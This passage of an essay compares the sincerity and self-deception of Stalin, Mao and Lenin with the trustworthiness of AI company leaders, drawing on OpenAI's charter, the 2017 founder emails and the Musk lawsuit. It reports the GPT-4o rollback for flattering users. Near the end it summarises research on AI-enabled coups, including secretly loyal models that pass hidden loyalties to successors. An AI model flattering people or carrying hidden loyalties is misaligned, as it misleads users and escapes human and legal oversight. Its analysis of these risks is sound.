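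These are strong reasons not to use the diaries to estimate how many people believed, but weaker reasons to doubt that such believers existed. Stepan Podlubny, a kulak's son who hid his origins, used his diary to track his efforts to become a proper Soviet man. When relatives' starving children wrote to his mother for help, he noted that "for some reason" the letter made him smile. He also wrote about his concealment and, after the police arrested his mother, called Stalin "our Russian Nero", both of which he would have left out if he had been writing to please the police.

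Pyatakov was describing the same effort when he boasted that a true Bolshevik would believe black was white. But he, Denisevskaya and Podlubny were adjusting to a line that other people had set and could enforce. After 1930 Stalin set the line himself, so their examples do not show that he had to struggle in the same way.

Some of the apparent contradictions arise because "ideology" has several meanings. The historian Michael David-Fox distinguishes several of them, including a doctrine, a worldview, a way of talking, a performance and a faith. Brezhnev performed a doctrine that hardly interested him, and Stalin may have held the worldview without the faith. Calling either of them simply a believer or a cynic hides these differences.

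### Can anyone test this?

A sceptic could object that these ideas fit any document, so a historian would learn nothing by applying them. A leader who tells the truth is counted as sincere, one who lies as lying for the cause, and one who does both as deceiving himself.

The idea of self-deception is useful only if self-deceivers behave differently from both honest believers and cynics. We should expect them to, especially when the public is not watching.

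| Situation | Honest believer | Cynic | Self-deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy may be failing | Asks for bad news | Wants the truth for himself and hides it from others | Avoids bad news, even in private |
| Preparing for failure | Takes sensible precautions | Prepares carefully and in secret | Prepares little, since that would mean admitting doubt |
| Acting on the belief is costly | Usually acts on it | Finds an excuse not to | Usually acts on it, until he can no longer ignore the cost |

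An example with invented numbers shows how the idea might fail the test. Suppose a historian starts by thinking a leader is equally likely to be an honest believer, a cynic or a self-deceiver. She finds that he punished an adviser for a private warning, which 10% of honest believers, 20% of cynics and 60% of self-deceivers would do. The chance that he was deceiving himself rises from a third to two-thirds. She then finds that he secretly prepared for failure, which 30% of honest believers, 70% of cynics and 10% of self-deceivers would do. If the two findings are independent, the chance of self-deception falls to 26%, and cynicism becomes the most likely explanation at 61%.

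Mao's damaging decision to sow less grain for 1959 shows that he believed the harvest reports. Stalin seems to have deceived himself in 1932, when he treated evidence that a quota was unrealistic as proof of treason. But he was plainly lying in 1933, when he denied the famine while the Politburo secretly approved food aid. A ruler's sincerity therefore has to be tested separately for each belief.

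How a ruler treats advisers and messengers can still be misleading evidence of what he believes. A cynic may silence advisers because they gossip, and an honest believer may have good reason to distrust a particular messenger. It helps to ask whether the ruler also neglected other ways to find out what was happening, as Mao did until late 1960.

### Blame and danger

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) notes that philosophers disagree about whether people are morally responsible for deceiving themselves. A person who does it on purpose seems as guilty as a liar, but if it happens without his noticing, it is harder to say what he should have done differently.

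The Victorian mathematician William Clifford described a shipowner who suspects that his old ship is unsafe. Repairs would be expensive, so he reminds himself how many voyages it has survived and puts his trust in Providence. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes the ship is safe, and it sinks with everyone on board. Clifford held him guilty of their deaths because he had no right to that belief. Clifford added that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had come home safely.

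Clifford's argument applies even more strongly to a ruler, who has more ways of checking than a shipowner and more lives at stake. A liar who knows that people are dying and carries on seems worse than someone who has avoided finding out. But a ruler who has made it dangerous to bring him bad news is responsible for his own ignorance, so he deserves only a little less blame. Excusing him would also reward people for avoiding the facts, if von Hippel and Trivers are right that self-deceivers escape some of the punishment liars receive.

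A self-deceived ruler may be more dangerous than a liar. A liar knows the harm his policy does and can abandon it when it threatens him, while a self-deceiver may not see the threat. The self-deceiver is probably also better at winning followers, many of whom would have left an obvious fraud.

A ruler who has deceived himself may be horrified when he finally learns the truth, which gives him a reason to stop that a liar lacks if he feels safe and does not care about the dead. The report from Xinyang seems to have horrified Mao in this way, but people there had already starved by the time it reached him.

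## Whether good intentions are a reason to trust the leaders of AI companies

The leaders of the largest AI companies promise that AI will bring plenty for everyone and say that no small group should control it. They are also racing to build it, which for now gives them a great deal of power. Historians can judge Lenin and Mao by what they did, but people have to decide whether to trust AI leaders before knowing how things will turn out.

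### What they have promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, aimed to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. It defined AGI as systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power", and to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it if that rival came close to building AGI first. This would typically apply if the rival had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival met these conditions, just as communist leaders would judge for themselves when to give up power.

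Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made broader promises in 2026. In OpenAI's *Our principles*, he said the company would resist letting AI "consolidate power in the hands of the few". Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, promised everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" and called for an international organization that could help slow AI development when needed. The Decoder noted that Altman was offering people access to AI, not a choice among many competing providers, so OpenAI could stay at the centre. A personal AGI that runs on OpenAI's computers is a useful tool, but OpenAI can change it or switch it off.

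OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the nonprofit kept control of the business and a stake worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft got a 27% stake and that the deal lifted limits on how OpenAI could raise money. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, though its own directors also sit on the company's board.

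Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees are neither employees nor investors. The trustees can choose a majority of the company's directors, and Anthropic says the trust also advises its leaders on how to maximize the benefits of AI.

### The emails of 2017

In 2017 OpenAI's founders realized they would need billions of dollars for computers and discussed creating a for-profit company. Elon Musk, one of the founders, proposed terms that OpenAI (2024) later published. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 people, and at 16 he would have about a quarter of the influence.

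Musk's promise to give up control was weaker than it sounds. He could have chosen four directors, and the other founders would have had three seats. New directors could have joined only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two of Musk's four could therefore have blocked the expansion of the board that was supposed to dilute his control.

On 20 September Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of the other founders, wrote to Musk and Altman. They said Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but had shown in the negotiations that control was extremely important to him. They did not accuse him of lying, but feared he would keep absolute control "despite current intent to the contrary", and objected to "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They said they shared Musk's own fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head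 of the rival laboratory DeepMind.

They also had doubts about Altman. They wrote that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and asked whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation" and how it connected to his political goals. Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

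The letter is good evidence of what Sutskever and Brockman feared, because they risked losing an important backer by sending it. It is weaker evidence about Musk and Altman. Sutskever and Brockman had their own stake in who controlled the company, and Musk left before anyone could find out whether he would have given up control. OpenAI also chose which emails to publish, and cut parts of them, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the letter from the court record, so its authenticity is not in doubt.

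Other messages show the founders thinking about how their ideals looked. In notes of a call that September, which OpenAI also released, Musk said they must "not lose moral high ground" as they moved away from a nonprofit. In January 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit. (It announced a for-profit arm in March 2019.) But he also wanted more work on safety, because it would not matter who won "if everyone dies". Like Stalin's letter to Menzhinsky, Brockman's message shows both sincere fear and concern for appearances. Brockman's is much more creditable, because he was proposing to earn a good reputation rather than fake evidence.

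Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose. In May 2026, a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder (2026), but the judge said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

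### The dispute of November 2026

The promises discussed so far are about sharing power among people, but in November 2026 AI leaders argued about whether people should hand power to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than any person. An Anthropic slide from several years earlier, disclosed in litigation, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

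The article also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026 he said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical" cases. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems shared out resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

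Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and that he compared the question to old arguments that autocracy is more efficient. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. That distinction is sound, but an AI system that shared out an economy's resources would be governing. Amodei had described such an economy only as a possibility. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

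Altman called a gradual handover to AI a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, also opposed it. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", since they were building much the same products. His criticism had some merit, but he was also positioning himself. These statements are weak evidence of anyone's intentions, because "human control" is popular and easy to praise. It can also mean control by a single human, so a leader who wanted to keep power for himself could sincerely defend it.

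### What trusting them assumes

Anyone who trusts the leaders of AI companies because of their good intentions has to assume that these leaders mean what they promise, that power won't change them, that they will hear the truth when something goes wrong, and that their successors will share their aim.

Some leaders of AI companies are probably sincere about their good intentions. In a private email in May 2015, Altman suggested to Musk a project whose technology would belong "to the world" through a nonprofit, with staff paid as in a start-up if it worked. This is only moderate evidence of sincerity, because Musk was known to worry about AI, and a cynic who wanted his support would have made a similar offer. The 2017 emails are stronger evidence that Sutskever and Brockman took the danger of dictatorship seriously. But sincerity doesn't guarantee good conduct. Lenin seems to have believed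 what he wrote in *The State and Revolution*, and he still closed the elected Constituent Assembly.

Trusting leaders for their good intentions assumes that power will not change them. Lenin's party stopped demanding a free press once it controlled the presses. OpenAI's leaders have changed their commitments less dramatically. Across nine annual tax filings, the company rewrote its mission statement six times and eventually removed every reference to safety, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it changed the wording to serve the same goal, and it still talks about safety elsewhere. It also needed money. Each change may have been sincere, but promises offer little protection if leaders can revise them when they become expensive. Sutskever and Brockman admitted in their letter that they had not pressed Musk about control because of the prospect of a financial return in two or three years.

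Leaders' good intentions are less of a reason to trust them if their successors may not share those intentions. The struggle to succeed Lenin favoured the ruthless, whatever the founders had wanted. Companies have better rules for replacing leaders, but those rules do not always work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days after the company replaced the board. Whether or not the board was right about Altman, a later board may hesitate to remove a worse leader. A successor can also be more willing to share power than the people who chose him, as Gorbachev was, but nobody can count on that.

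Leaders with good intentions may still not hear the truth. Mao's officials hid the famine partly because he had punished people for bad news. An AI executive cannot send anyone to a labour camp, yet Sutskever and Brockman kept their concerns to themselves for a while because they were "afraid of harming the relationship". If a company's founders hesitate to tell a colleague that he might become a dictator, junior employees will find it harder to speak up.

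AI advisers could make this worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had trained it partly on users' approval, which rewards a model for pleasing people. A leader could also mistake many copies of one model for many independent opinions. Suppose each adviser has an 80% chance of noticing that a plan is failing. If ten human advisers judge independently and speak freely, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If ten copies of one model always make the same mistake, the chance is still one in five.

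Since all four assumptions have to hold, the chance that they do is lower than it might seem. Say that the chance that a leader is sincere is 90%. If he is, the chance that power leaves him unchanged is 80%. If that holds too, the chance that his successors share his aim is 70%, and the chance that they all hear the truth is then 80%. Multiplying these invented numbers gives

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.40

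Proof that the leader was sincere would raise the result only to about 45%. So even if the emails showed whether Altman or Musk meant his promises, most of the uncertainty would remain.

### Power without followers

Stalin needed thousands of policemen to carry out the terror, and the August 1991 coup failed partly because commanders stalled. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check on power. Someone who can replace soldiers, officials and researchers with AI systems no longer needs many people to cooperate.

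They describe three dangers. A leader could openly make AI systems loyal to himself instead of to the law. Someone could secretly train a model to serve him, and that model could pass its loyalty on to later models it helped build. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them for planning, persuasion or hacking. Their argument applies to heads of government as well as company executives, and they recommend rules against using AI to seize power, checks for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent groups access to the strongest systems.

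No one has carried out such a coup, and soldiers and police are still human. But the argument applies to sincere leaders as well as cynical ones. A leader who believed that only he could keep AI safe might feel obliged to seize power before someone worse did.

### How far the comparison holds

The investor Peter Thiel said in 2018 that AI was communist because it helps central authorities use information about everyone. He was comparing what the technology makes possible, not the motives of the people who build it. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei objected to AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, in effect rejecting the role that Slezkine gives the Bolsheviks.

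The most important difference between AI companies and communist regimes is that the companies have no doctrine of revolutionary violence. None of them teaches that history requires destroying a class of people, and none has a secret police. In January 2018 Brockman wanted OpenAI to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, a Cold War phrase for preferring defeat to nuclear war. He meant that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world to win a race. The evidence about Stalin's shootings and Mao's grain quotas therefore gives little reason to expect mass killing by an AI company. The Soviet Union and China are also extreme cases, and most founders who make grand promises never rule anybody.

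AI leaders can also be taken to court. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* points out that OpenAI's founders gave their nonprofit a legally enforceable duty to put the public ahead of investors. No Russian could have sued Lenin for breaking the promises in *The State and Revolution*. Musk's suit against OpenAI made private emails public within a few years, whereas historians waited more than half a century for Stalin's private letters. But the suit ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI's promises had been broken. Before OpenAI restructured, Tech Policy Press warned that the attorneys general of Delaware and California might lose their power to enforce its mission. The nonprofit kept control of the company, so they should still have some power to do so.

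Competition can act as a check on AI companies, because competitors can expose one another's failings and customers can go elsewhere. But competition also pushes each company to move faster than it thinks safe, which OpenAI's charter named as a danger in 2018. Competition also stops being a check if one company gets so far ahead that the others no longer matter.

Employees of an AI company can resign and criticize it, which no member of Stalin's Politburo could safely do. Musk apparently told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because the company would be "much more important than any individual" once it was close to AGI. When nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023, they did so to make the board that was supposed to oversee Altman bring him back. Employees may also become easier to replace. Anthropic said that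 Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September 2026, and Altman and Pachocki want to build an automated AI researcher.

Elected governments are the strongest check on AI companies because they can pass laws, carry out inspections and, if necessary, stop a project by force. The Bolsheviks faced no such authority once they had dispersed the Constituent Assembly. A government can use this power only if it knows what a company has built. It would also have to be kept from using the same AI systems to avoid answering to voters.
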